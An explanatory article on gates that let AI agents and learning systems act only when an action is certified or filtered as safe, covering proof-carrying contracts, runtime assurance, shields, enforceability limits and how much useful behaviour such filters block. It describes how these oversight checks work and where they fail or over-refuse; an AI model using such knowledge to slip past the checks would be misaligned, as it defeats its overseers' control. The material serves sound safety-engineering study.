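# What useful behavior is lost when AI systems may take only provably safe actions

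## What it means to accept only certified actions, and how the loss is counted

Some designs for safe AI put a gate between an AI system and the world. The system may propose any action, but an action runs only if it comes with a certificate that a program can verify. The certificate is evidence, usually a formal proof, that the action satisfies a stated safety property. This rule, certificate-only acceptance, lets people use an AI system without trusting it or understanding how it chose its actions. But it also blocks safe and useful actions that nobody has proved safe.

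Engineers used similar gates long before AI agents existed. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) added a shield, which is computed from a formal and usually finite model of the environment and keeps the learner from taking unsafe actions. Aircraft and robots use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a trusted backup when safety is at risk. Shields and runtime assurance are both safety filters, which pass safe actions and replace unsafe ones before execution. Proof-carrying code applies the idea to whole programs. A computer accepts a program from an untrusted source only if it comes with a proof that it obeys the computer's rules. The simplest case is the allowlist (called a whitelist in older texts), a list of approved programs or operations.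 It also refuses everything else by default, but its entries often rest on someone's approval rather than proof.

### How the gate works

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by calling tools such as e-mail and payment services. In the paper's running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The specification, the formal statement of what counts as safe, has three clauses: spending commitments must stay within 2,000 euros, the passport must go only to the consulate, and every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

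The agent proposes a call, such as booking the Hotel Aurora for 900 euros. A prover, which can be the agent's own model, an automated proof tool or a separate AI system, then searches for a certificate. The gate itself works out what the proof must establish, using the contract and a model of what each tool can do. Let C(s) mean "the clauses hold in state s" and D(s, s′) mean "the model allows state s′ during a call that starts in s". The proof must show that D(s, s′) implies C(s′) for every s′ and for every starting state s consistent with the agent's information. It must also show that the model allows at least one outcome, since otherwise a call that the model does not cover would pass because there would be no outcomes to check. A small checker verifies the proof. If the proof is correct, the call runs. Otherwise, nothing runs and the agent gets the reason as an error message.

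The division of labor between prover and checker goes back to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Finding a proof can take a long search, while checking one is quick and mechanical, so the prover does the hard work and nobody needs to trust it. A faulty or malicious prover can cause refusals but cannot get an unsafe action through. The checker must be trusted, and above all it must be sound, which means that it never accepts an action that violates the specification, given its model of the world. A certification method is complete if it accepts every action that satisfies the specification. Gates of this kind are required to be sound but mostly are not complete, and much of the useful behavior they lose consists of actions that satisfy the specification but are not accepted.

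After a refusal, the system still has to do something, which is called the fallback. The travel agent's fallback is to do nothing and try again. A shield placed after the learner replaces the unsafe choice with a safe one. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a gate on an agent that handles files accepts the plan's steps up to the first one that fails its conditions, and lists the blocked steps for the user. Vehicles have less freedom in choosing a fallback. A car can brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives circling in a safe holding pattern as the equivalent. How much useful behavior is lost in a refusal depends heavily on how good the fallback is.

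### Refusing by default and allowing by default

Most everyday security software permits anything it doesn't specifically prohibit. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts antivirus programs, which block what they recognize as bad, with allowlists, which permit only what is known to be good. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic argument for the stricter default and credits it to a suggestion by E. Glaser ten years earlier. The argument is that designers of any large system will overlook some cases. If the mechanism grants permissions, a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and in normal use that can go unnoticed for a long time.

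The argument is good, but it depends on somebody noticing the refusals. A clerk locked out of a file will complain the same morning. An AI agent that is refused an action may change its plan and continue, and the customer who gets a slightly worse itinerary never learns about the better one. Unless the operator logs refusals and has someone review them, the useful behavior lost to this kind of gate can go unnoticed, just as the harm allowed by a permissive gate can.

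There is also middle ground. Sedgewick and colleagues describe a graylist of items that nobody has yet classed as good or bad, where the software might ask the user or alert an administrator. A hybrid design does the same for AI actions: it runs certified actions directly and sends the uncertified ones to a monitor, a runtime check or a person. Here a monitor is a check that estimates whether an action is safe without proving it, and so can miss. (In runtime assurance the same word covers the trusted component that triggers the switch to the backup.)

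### Five sources of loss

A gate can cost its users a useful action for five reasons, and they call for different repairs.

The gate may block an action because it really does violate the specification. Suppose the best hotel for this family has a rating of 6.8, below the minimum the family specified, because other guests dislike the parking. The gate correctly blocks the booking, and better theorem proving would not change that. The family loses a good hotel because of its own clause, and the remedy is to rewrite the clause. This loss does not count as a false rejection, which is the refusal of an action that was safe.

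A missing proof is different because the required statement is true but the prover returns no certificate. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that no general procedure decides every statement their contracts can express. A proof can also arrive too late, because the world keeps changing while the prover works and each proof covers only a limited period. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives a small example. The certificate is a table for calculating powers, in which each column holds a base, an exponent, the result, and a pointer to the column with the previous step. A table that contains only the column for 2² = 4 is correct but fails the check because the column for 2¹ = 2 is absent. Another table has every step but fails because one pointer, which the calculation never uses, is out of range. Changing that pointer from 0 to 1 fixes the table.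 In practice, the reasons for missing proofs probably range from slips that take a moment to fix to the absence of any proof.

If the model is pessimistic, the statement to be proved can be false in the model even though the action is safe in the world, and a better prover won't help. The tool models in the travel example may be coarse and include outcomes that never happen, as long as they include all those that do. Control engineers face the same problem with physical systems. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safe regions engineers can compute for complex systems may fall far short of the largest possible one. Their example of a car approaching a wall illustrates this. A car that can brake at 1 meter per second squared can stop within d meters from any speed up to √(2d), which is 4 meters per second at 8 meters. If the engineers doubt the brakes and assume half the deceleration, the limit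 falls to √d, or about 2.8 meters per second. Their gate then rejects every speed between 2.8 and 4 meters per second, even though all of them were safe.

Even with an accurate model, a system loses much useful behavior if the tolerated risk is zero. A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of later leading to a bad state, and Heck, Macák and colleagues note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that it may block most actions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) loosens the rule and blocks an action only if it raises the probability of a violation by more than a set threshold over the safest option. This restores some of the lost behavior but gives up the guarantee, because, as Heck and colleagues show,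 a series of steps that each pass the threshold can still push the total risk over the limit.

Finally, there may be no specification that covers the action. For example, no formula captures whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties to a contract appoint an "expert" at signing, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, whose verdict then counts as the truth. The checker can use that verdict, but the certificate then shows only that the hotel scored 7, not that the family will like it. If nobody has specified even an expert, the gate has nothing to check and blocks the action. Such actions are marginal in a travel contract, but they could be a much larger share of what a general-purpose AI system does. This matters for "guaranteed safe AI", a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

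### Counting the loss

The simplest measure is the false rejection rate, the share of safe actions that the gate refuses. If 950 of 1,000 proposed actions are safe and the prover finds certificates for 760 of those 950, the gate refuses the other 190, a false rejection rate of 20%. Because the checker is sound, the gate also refuses all 50 unsafe actions. The overall refusal rate of 24% is the wrong measure of the loss because it includes these 50 actions, which the gate is meant to refuse.

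The figure of 950 safe actions is hard to establish. An evaluator has to determine which actions were safe by some means other than the gate, such as human review or a more accurate simulation, and the result depends on what the evaluator counts as safe. Suppose 30 of the 190 refused actions carried a one-in-a-million risk of harm. An evaluator who treats any risk as a violation will report 160 false rejections out of 920, or 17%, for the same gate. If no specification covers an action, the evaluator has no formal standard to apply and must use their own judgment.

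Permissiveness is the complement of this loss, the share of safe behavior that the gate lets through, which is 80% here. Researchers on shields often define it over whole policies, where a policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. Heck and colleagues say that a shield allows a policy if it leaves all of the policy's choices unchanged, and they compare shields by the sets of policies they allow. This approach can capture losses that counting refusals misses. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learner never proposes anything else and the log contains no refusals, however short the list is.

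In physical systems, what matters is usually how much the safety filter interferes. Hobbs and colleagues list how long the backup is in control, how large a change it makes, how close to the safety limit it steps in, and how much room the safe region leaves the main controller. These measures can rank filters differently, since a filter that makes small adjustments all day may bother no one, while one that acts once a year may ruin the flight.

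Users ultimately care about results. For a learning system, the result is the reward it collects, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* warns that a shield may restrict exploration and leave the learner with a worse policy. Counting blocked actions doesn't capture this loss, because it comes from what the learner never tried. For an AI agent, the usual measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes. Ciliberto and colleagues want evaluators to report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, so that a gate that rejects everything isn't counted as a successful defense. They would also count the time spent searching for proofs and checking them, the requests that expire before approval, and the work of writing the contract. They have proved their design's guarantees but have not yet run such an evaluation on it, so its usefulness is still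 unknown.

### From single steps to whole tasks

A false rejection rate of 20% may be tolerable for isolated actions, but agents work through long sequences of steps, and one rejected step can stop the whole task. If every step of a ten-step task has to pass the gate, and each passes independently with probability p, the whole task passes with probability p¹⁰. That is about 82% when p is 98%, 60% when p is 95%, and 11% when p is 80%, the rate at which the gate in the example above accepts safe actions.

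| Chance that each step passes | Ten steps pass, if independent | Possible range, if steps depend on each other | Independent steps, with one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 81.7% | 80% to 98% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 50% to 95% | 97.5% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 0% to 80% | 66.5% |

Independence is a strong assumption. An agent with a step rate of 80% can complete 80% of its tasks if the refusals cluster in a few difficult ones, but it will complete almost none if nearly every task includes a refusal. The step rate alone therefore does not determine how useful an agent will be.

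Retries affect the completion rate more than anything else. The last column of the table gives each refused step one more attempt with the same chance of success, and the agent then completes two tasks in three even with the weakest gate. That is optimistic, because a second attempt helps only if the cause of the refusal can be removed. An agent can fix a malformed proof, but an action that no specification covers will be refused every time, however the agent words it. If half of the refusals at the 80% gate are permanent in this way, unlimited retries raise the share of steps that pass to 90%, but the share of ten-step tasks completed to only 35%.

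Beyond that point the agent needs another way to reach its goal. In the travel example, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, and the gate refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract keeps the first rating. It then books the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8. The family lost nothing through the refusal and arguably ended up better off. If the Aurora had been full and every other hotel in town unrated, the agent would have had to request a few more ratings, or the family might have lost the trip.

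## What theory says must be lost and what need not be

Two mathematical results together show which part of the loss engineers can hope to recover. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem which implies that no automatic check of arbitrary programs can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. In 2025 a group of control researchers proved that a learning system behind an ideal gate can do as well as the best system that never fails.

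### The limit from logic

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has a given property of behavior, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A property of behavior concerns what a program does when it runs, such as never sending the passport to anyone but the consulate. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "passport".

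The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program obeys the passport rule. For any program A and input x, we can write a program T that first runs A on x in a sealed simulation, where A can't send anything, and then e-mails the passport to a stranger. T breaks the rule if A stops, but is safe if A runs forever, because it then never reaches the e-mail. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether A stops on x, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

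So a checker for general programs can't be sound, complete and certain to finish, and certificate gates give up completeness. Letting the search for a proof run without a time limit would not restore it. If every safe program had a certificate, one could run A on x while going through all possible certificates for T in order of length. Eventually either A would stop or a valid certificate would turn up, which would solve the halting problem. Any sound certificate system for general programs therefore leaves some safe programs with no certificate for even the best prover to find.

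### Why the limit matters less in practice

The theorem doesn't show how many useful programs fall into that gap. T is a contrived program that nobody would want to run. More importantly, someone who asks an AI system for help rarely needs one particular program, and if one program that does the job can't be proved safe, another may be. Programmers often rewrite code so that it can be proved safe, for instance when the Linux kernel rejects one of their eBPF programs (small programs that run inside the operating system).

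Suppose the travel agent writes a script that requests hotel offers page by page until the website runs out of pages, and the specification allows at most 500 requests. The prover can't show that the website ever runs out, so the gate refuses the script. The agent then adds a counter that stops the loop after 500 requests, which makes the proof trivial. The two versions differ only when the original would have made more than 500 requests, so the family loses nothing the specification allowed.

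The same method works for any rule that a program can check as it runs. If a test comes before every step that matters, the program follows the rule whatever the rest of its code does. If the program was already safe, the test never stops it, and its behavior is unchanged except that it runs more slowly. For rules of this kind, Rice's theorem means that a verifier must reject some safe programs, but the behavior of each is still available from a version with the tests added.

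The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, so it does not cover systems with finitely many states. An algorithm can check every state of such a system, which is how engineers compute shields. Every real computer is also finite, but 1,000 bits of memory already allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical only for systems that are small or that someone has simplified first.

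### Which rules a run-time check can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it checks each step of a program and halts the program just before a violation. Such a monitor applies its rule exactly, unlike the fallible monitors in hybrid designs. But it can use only the steps so far, not what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

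Schneider derived three conditions from these restrictions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. A run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps. Once it has, no later step can undo the violation. Rules that meet all three conditions, such as the 2,000-euro cap on the family's trip, are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

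Many reasonable demands cannot be enforced by a monitor that observes a single run of a system and blocks forbidden actions. One is "whoever pays will eventually get the service", because at any moment the service may still be on its way. Schneider describes a monitor that forbids a seller to do anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but the seller can then do nothing, and the monitor cannot make the delivery happen. Such a monitor cannot enforce secrecy either, because whether an e-mail gives away a secret depends on whether the e-mail would have been different if the secret had been different, and no single run contains that information.

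When designers cannot enforce the exact rule, they enforce a stricter one that implies it, which also blocks some useful behavior. For example, Schneider's rule for preventing file leaks forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything and moves to one that forbids sending when the program reads a file. This rule would stop an agent from reading a public train timetable and then e-mailing the family a departure time, although no secret is at stake. Schneider points out that any stricter rule also enforces the original, even one that permits nothing.

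A monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Twelve years later, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separated the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, and worked out exactly which rules are enforceable given that split. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because that rule is broken by time passing. Similarly, a gate can keep the travel agent from filing a false visa application but can't ensure that it files a correct one before the deadline.

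Computability also limits what monitors can enforce. A monitor is itself a program, so it can enforce a rule only if it can work out in time whether the next step is allowed. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, showed that for this reason no monitor can enforce some of the rules in the class from Schneider's original analysis. They also compared monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. Such checks can enforce exactly the rules for which an algorithm can always decide whether a program complies. By Rice's theorem, this excludes most interesting rules about behavior.

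### Holding actions back instead of refusing them

Schneider's monitors can do little except halt the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave monitors more freedom and examined what they could then enforce. They wanted a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of what a program does when the program obeys the rule, so transparency is the formal version of having no false rejections. A monitor that must be sound but need not be transparent can enforce any rule by letting nothing through, which Ligatti and colleagues remark is often not useful.

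They compared four kinds of monitor. One can only halt the program, another can also drop single actions, a third can halt the program and insert actions, and the edit automaton can do all of these. If the monitor has to pass on each permitted action before it looks at the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four enforce exactly the safety properties. But if the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to what the program did, an edit automaton can enforce any rule on runs of finite length, provided that an algorithm can tell whether a given sequence of actions complies. It holds back actions until the sequence so far complies, then releases them together.

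Their example is a small market where customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. A monitor that can only halt or drop actions has no good option when a customer takes three apples before paying. If it lets the action through, the customer may never pay, and if it drops the action, it may block an honest purchase. The edit automaton holds the action until it sees what the customer does next. If the customer pays for three apples, it releases both actions together, so an honest customer is only slightly delayed. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the sale.

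For AI agents, this turns some refusals into delays. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system on a similar principle for agents that change databases. In their example, an application has approved changing an invoice from pending to paid. The system runs the agent's command inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open so that it can still undo every change. If the database has also created a notification that nobody approved, the system cancels both changes. Otherwise, it makes the invoice change permanent. In tests on 206 public business tasks, the system preserved every clean run and stopped every incorrect change.

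Databases are a favorable case because they were built to undo unfinished changes. A payment to an outside bank can't be undone this way, so Zhang and colleagues can only detect the discrepancy and stop any dependent steps. Holding back actions also fails when the program needs an answer to continue. For example, an agent can't plan the rest of a trip while its request for a hotel's price is being held. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this and say the stricter, action-by-action standard is often right for interactive programs.

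### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), however, proves that a good enough safety filter doesn't permanently limit how well a learner can perform. Many researchers in reinforcement learning had assumed that safety filters do.

The result depends on an exact definition of which states are safe. Some states are failures, such as a car touching a wall, and others lead to failure whatever the driver does. In the example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car that is 8 meters from the wall and moving at 5 meters per second can no longer stop in time. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, some way of acting keeps the system inside the set, whatever happens by chance. Combining two such sets gives another, so there is a largest controlled-invariant set that contains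 no failures. This is the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, written Ω*. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop before the wall.

An action is safe in a given state if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter, also called least restrictive, leaves every safe action alone and replaces every other action with a safe one. Its false rejection rate is zero under this definition of safety.

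Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes actions and observes what happens, and it needs no information about when the filter changes those actions. Three results follow if the filter is perfect. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, however poor the learner's early actions are. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one. And if a policy comes within some small ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the return of the best policy that never fails. Return here means the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

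In the proof, V(s) is the best return obtainable from state s, and s′ is the next state. For the best safe policy, V(s) is the maximum of r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] over all safe actions a, where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and E the average over chance. In the filtered environment, the learner may propose any action, but the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a), the action that the filter φ outputs. The maximum is therefore taken over all actions the filter can output. These are exactly the safe actions, because the filter by definition outputs only safe actions and leaves a safe proposal unchanged. Both cases therefore have the same equation for V. Since γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both cases.

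The example below illustrates this with invented values for a single decision. Each number is the driver's long-run return after choosing that maneuver, and both filters replace any maneuver they block with braking.

| Maneuver | Safe? | No filter | Perfect filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the car ahead | Yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overtake | Yes | 7 | 7 | 4 |
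| Squeeze through a gap | No | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Best available | | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The perfect filter leaves the driver with 7, the best safe value, though the best value overall was 10. The theorem doesn't cover that difference, because Oh and colleagues compare the filtered learner only with the best safe policy. If the specification forbids something valuable, all of that value is lost, however good the filter is. The same applies to any action with even a tiny chance of failure, because Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Heck and colleagues proved that when a specification tolerates some risk, a shield can't in general keep both full safety and full permissiveness.

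The table also shows that a bad fallback worsens performance while the driver is learning but doesn't lower the final result. Braking is a poor substitute for squeezing through the gap, but a driver who has learned that trying the gap leads to braking will overtake instead. This depends on the driver learning with the filter in place. Earlier work on control systems found that a controller unaware of its filter may keep proposing the same blocked action and be overruled every time, which makes the system jerk back and forth. An AI agent trained without the gate could waste its attempts in a similar way.

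The theorem rests on assumptions that many real systems don't meet. A perfect filter must exist, and the engineers must have it. Every training run must start inside Ω*. The rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. An AI travel agent works with websites that change their terms every week, so its dynamics do change. The learning algorithm's own conditions, such as trying enough different actions, must also hold with the filter in place. Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorem describes only what the learner reaches after enough training, not how long that takes.

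### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a test suite for safe learning. In both, they used a two-wheeled robot called Car. In Goal, the robot drives to a fixed target inside a walled square and must not touch the wall or any of four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for moving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall around it.

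Ω* cannot be computed exactly for either task, because the standard numerical method handles at most about six continuous dimensions and the robot's observations have 40 in Circle and 72 in Goal. The team therefore trained a neural network for 2 million steps to act as the fallback, and built two approximate filters around it. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the robot comes to a near standstill without a violation. The value filter instead uses the network's estimate of how safe the situation is.

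The researchers trained the robot for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle, running each experiment with five random seeds. With the rollout filter the robot committed no violations in either task. With the value filter it committed some, but fewer than with either of two comparison methods. One, soft actor-critic, is a standard algorithm whose only protection here was that a violation ended the attempt. The other, constrained policy optimization, keeps expected violations below a set limit. In both tasks the filtered robots' final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered ones. The rollout filter did best in Circle, where it clearly beat both comparison methods and learned much faster than the others. This is probably because Circle rewards speed, so an unfiltered robot keeps crashing into the wall, while a filtered one spends its training on driving that earns reward.

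This is good evidence that a filter need not slow learning down. It is weaker evidence about how much reward is lost to safety, because neither task offers much reward for breaking the rules. Crossing the wall doesn't get the robot around the circle any faster, and since a violation ended the attempt, even the unfiltered robot had a strong reason to stay inside. An experiment in which a forbidden shortcut earned more reward would show a gap like the one between 10 and 7 in the table above. The zero also depends on the filter predicting exactly what the robot will do, which is possible in a simulator but not always with a real robot on a wet floor.

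### What a pessimistic model costs

For the car in front of the wall, doubts about the brakes lowered the permitted speed. In traffic, the same caution requires a longer gap. A car driving at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) must always be able to stop before a stationary obstacle. The stopping distance is v²/(2b) meters at speed v and deceleration b, so the car needs 25 meters if its brakes actually deliver 8 meters per second squared. If the engineers assume only 4 in the proof, the required gap doubles to 50 meters.

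This hardly matters for one car on an empty road, but it greatly reduces traffic on a full lane where every car keeps the required gap. If cars are 5 meters long, each takes up 30 meters of road under the true value and 55 under the assumed one. At 20 meters per second, 2,400 cars an hour pass a given point in the first case and about 1,309 in the second. That is a 45% loss of traffic, even though every car could have stopped in time at the shorter distance.

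| Braking assumed in the proof (m/s²) | Required gap | Cars per hour | Cars per hour with 1 second of reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (true value) | 25 m | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| 6 | 33 m | 1,878 | 1,234 |
| 5 | 40 m | 1,600 | 1,108 |
| 4 | 50 m | 1,309 | 960 |
| 2 | 100 m | 686 | 576 |

The basic calculation leaves out reaction time, during which the car continues at full speed. One second of reaction time adds 20 meters to every gap, as the last column shows. Fewer cars then fit on the road with or without the pessimistic assumption, and the share lost to that assumption falls from 45% to a third. The example also assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly at any moment. Real cars need some distance to stop, and a proof that accounted for this could allow much smaller gaps.

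Drivers could also respond by slowing down. With reaction time again left out, flow under the assumed braking of 4 meters per second squared peaks at about 2,277 cars an hour, at a speed of about 6.3 meters per second. That is nearly as many cars as at 20 meters per second with the true braking value, but every trip takes about three times as long. Measuring only cars per hour would therefore miss almost all of the loss caused by the pessimistic proof.

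The filter that requires 50 meters may well be the least restrictive one for its own model. If the model includes brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², Ω* shrinks accordingly, and the filter blocks nothing that is safe in the model. A learner behind this filter will reach the best return possible in the model, as the theorem guarantees, but will still leave almost half of the lane's capacity unused. A claim that a filter is least restrictive therefore means little unless we know what the model assumes.

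### The distance to the perfect filter

The theorem of Oh and colleagues shows that a learner with a perfect filter loses nothing compared with the best safe policy. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can provide such a filter for arbitrary programs, but an algorithm can compute one exactly for a small finite model. For systems between these extremes, such as the robot in Safety Gymnasium, engineers approximate the filter and may come close.

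When a system learns while a safety filter restricts its actions, its eventual loss has two parts. The first is the difference between the best policy and the best safe policy, which was 10 − 7 = 3 in the driving table. This part comes from the specification. The second is the difference between the best safe policy and what the system achieves with its actual filter, which was 7 − 6 = 1. This part is avoidable and comes from the filter's imperfections, which missing proofs, coarse approximations and pessimistic models all make worse.

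How much of the loss is avoidable depends on what the engineers can find out. If the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², better measurements would recover all the lost traffic. If they deliver 8 on dry roads and 4 on wet ones, a single proof for all weather has to assume 4, and the cars do need the 50 meters when it rains. A gate with a reliable road sensor could use a separate proof for each condition and, on dry days, let all 2,400 cars an hour through while still guaranteeing safety.

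## Shields in reinforcement learning: how they are built and how much they block

Engineers compute a shield from a list of states, the states each action can lead to, and a safety property, such as a set of failure states the system must never enter. The result is a table of the actions allowed in each state. How much useful behavior this table blocks depends mostly on how the designers treat chance.

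### Computing the table

The car in front of the wall can also be modeled on a track divided into cells. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed, which ranges from 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step the driver raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and the car then moves forward at the new speed. If the new speed exceeds the number of free cells, the car hits the wall.

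The algorithm first assumes that every state is safe, then removes states in rounds. In the first round it removes every state in which all actions cause a crash. These include a car at speed 2 with no free cells, because even a braking car moves one cell, and a car at speed 3 with one free cell or none. In the second round it removes the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a state already removed. This removes the car at speed 3 with two free cells, which can only brake to speed 2 with no cells left. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. In the remaining states, a car at speed 2 has at least one free cell and a car at speed 3 has at least three.

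These states form Ω* for this model, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the car inside it. With three free cells ahead, the table looks like this:

| Speed | Speed up | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | (top speed) | blocked | allowed |

Real positions and speeds are continuous, so engineers have to divide them into regions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) treats each region as one state and assumes an action can lead from one region to another if it can do so from at least one point in the first. This is pessimistic, because the shield has to guard against the worst point in every region.

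In one of their test cases, a player must keep a ball bouncing and can hit it only when it is at least 4 meters up. A rigorous tool, which covers every possible outcome, took 41 hours to build a shield with 3.6 million regions. When the researchers doubled the tool's time step, it ran for more than 24 hours and classed even the starting state as unsafe. A shield built from that result would block every action, although a safe way to play exists. The researchers' own method, which simulates a few points in each region, took 19 minutes. It can miss outcomes, so its shield comes without a proof of safety, but a player acting at random under this shield never failed in a million runs.

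The number of states also limits what engineers can shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* describes a shield for the arcade game Pac-Man, whose full model has about 10⁵⁰ states. The researchers left out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots Pac-Man had already eaten, and still had about 10¹² states. They looked only ten steps ahead, and computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) avoided computing all the risks in advance. In their version of the game Snake, the shield works out the risks of the next crossing while the snake is still in the corridor. It could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

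Model size still limits shielding in 2026. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects shields to standard training software. TempestPy has to list every state explicitly, so it works only for small models. The user also has to write the model in a formal language, except for a family of grid worlds, where the software generates it. Pranger and Könighofer note that reinforcement learning researchers have rarely used shields. The measurements below therefore come from games, grid worlds and simulated controllers.

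### Restricting the choice or correcting it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces a blocked action with an allowed one. According to Pranger and Könighofer, the replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action the agent rates highest. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that can work with a changing list of actions, whereas post-shields work with any algorithm. But when a post-shield replaces an action, the agent sees the result of an action it didn't propose, which can distort what it learns.

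Brorholt and colleagues used the same two names for a slightly different comparison. Their pre-shield was active during training, while their post-shield came in only afterwards, to correct an agent that had trained without it. The pre-shielded agents generally did better. In the cruise-control case, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, and a lower cost means closer following. The researchers tried four ways for the post-shield to pick a replacement when several actions were safe:

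| Shield | Average cost | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|
| After training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training, fewest corrections | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |

The agent trained with the shield had a cost 39% below the random baseline and 36% below the best corrected agent. Among the corrected agents, the one with the fewest corrections had the highest cost, so the number of corrections is a poor guide to how much performance is lost.

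This fits the perfect-filter theorem, which also assumes that the agent learns with the filter in place. But the training setup probably explains part of the gap in this table. The penalty for a crash was only 10, while the total cost per run was more than 11,000, so the unshielded learner had little incentive to avoid crashing.

### When zero risk means standing still

So far the car's brakes have always worked. Suppose instead that they fail in one step out of a thousand, and the car keeps its speed for that step. A car at speed 1 with no free cells can now hit the wall, so the algorithm removes that state. In the next round it removes speed 1 with one free cell, then with two, and so on until every state with a moving car is gone and the car can only stand still. A classical shield blocks any risk above zero, even though a car at speed 1 with 30 free cells would crash only after 31 brake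 failures in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹³.

A shield can avoid this problem by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. A ten-step shield would let this car drive, because the car can't reach the wall in ten steps at speed 1. But the shield doesn't check beyond that limit, so it can allow a move that leaves the agent trapped later. With three or four ghosts in the maze, the ten-step shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* could not keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before he finished the game.

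The other way is to tolerate some risk, as the same paper's threshold rule, the delta-shield, does. Let v(a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a and acts as safely as possible from then on, and let v* be the smallest value of v among the actions available in that state. The shield allows a if δ·v(a) ≤ v*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, with δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk, and with δ = 0 every action passes.

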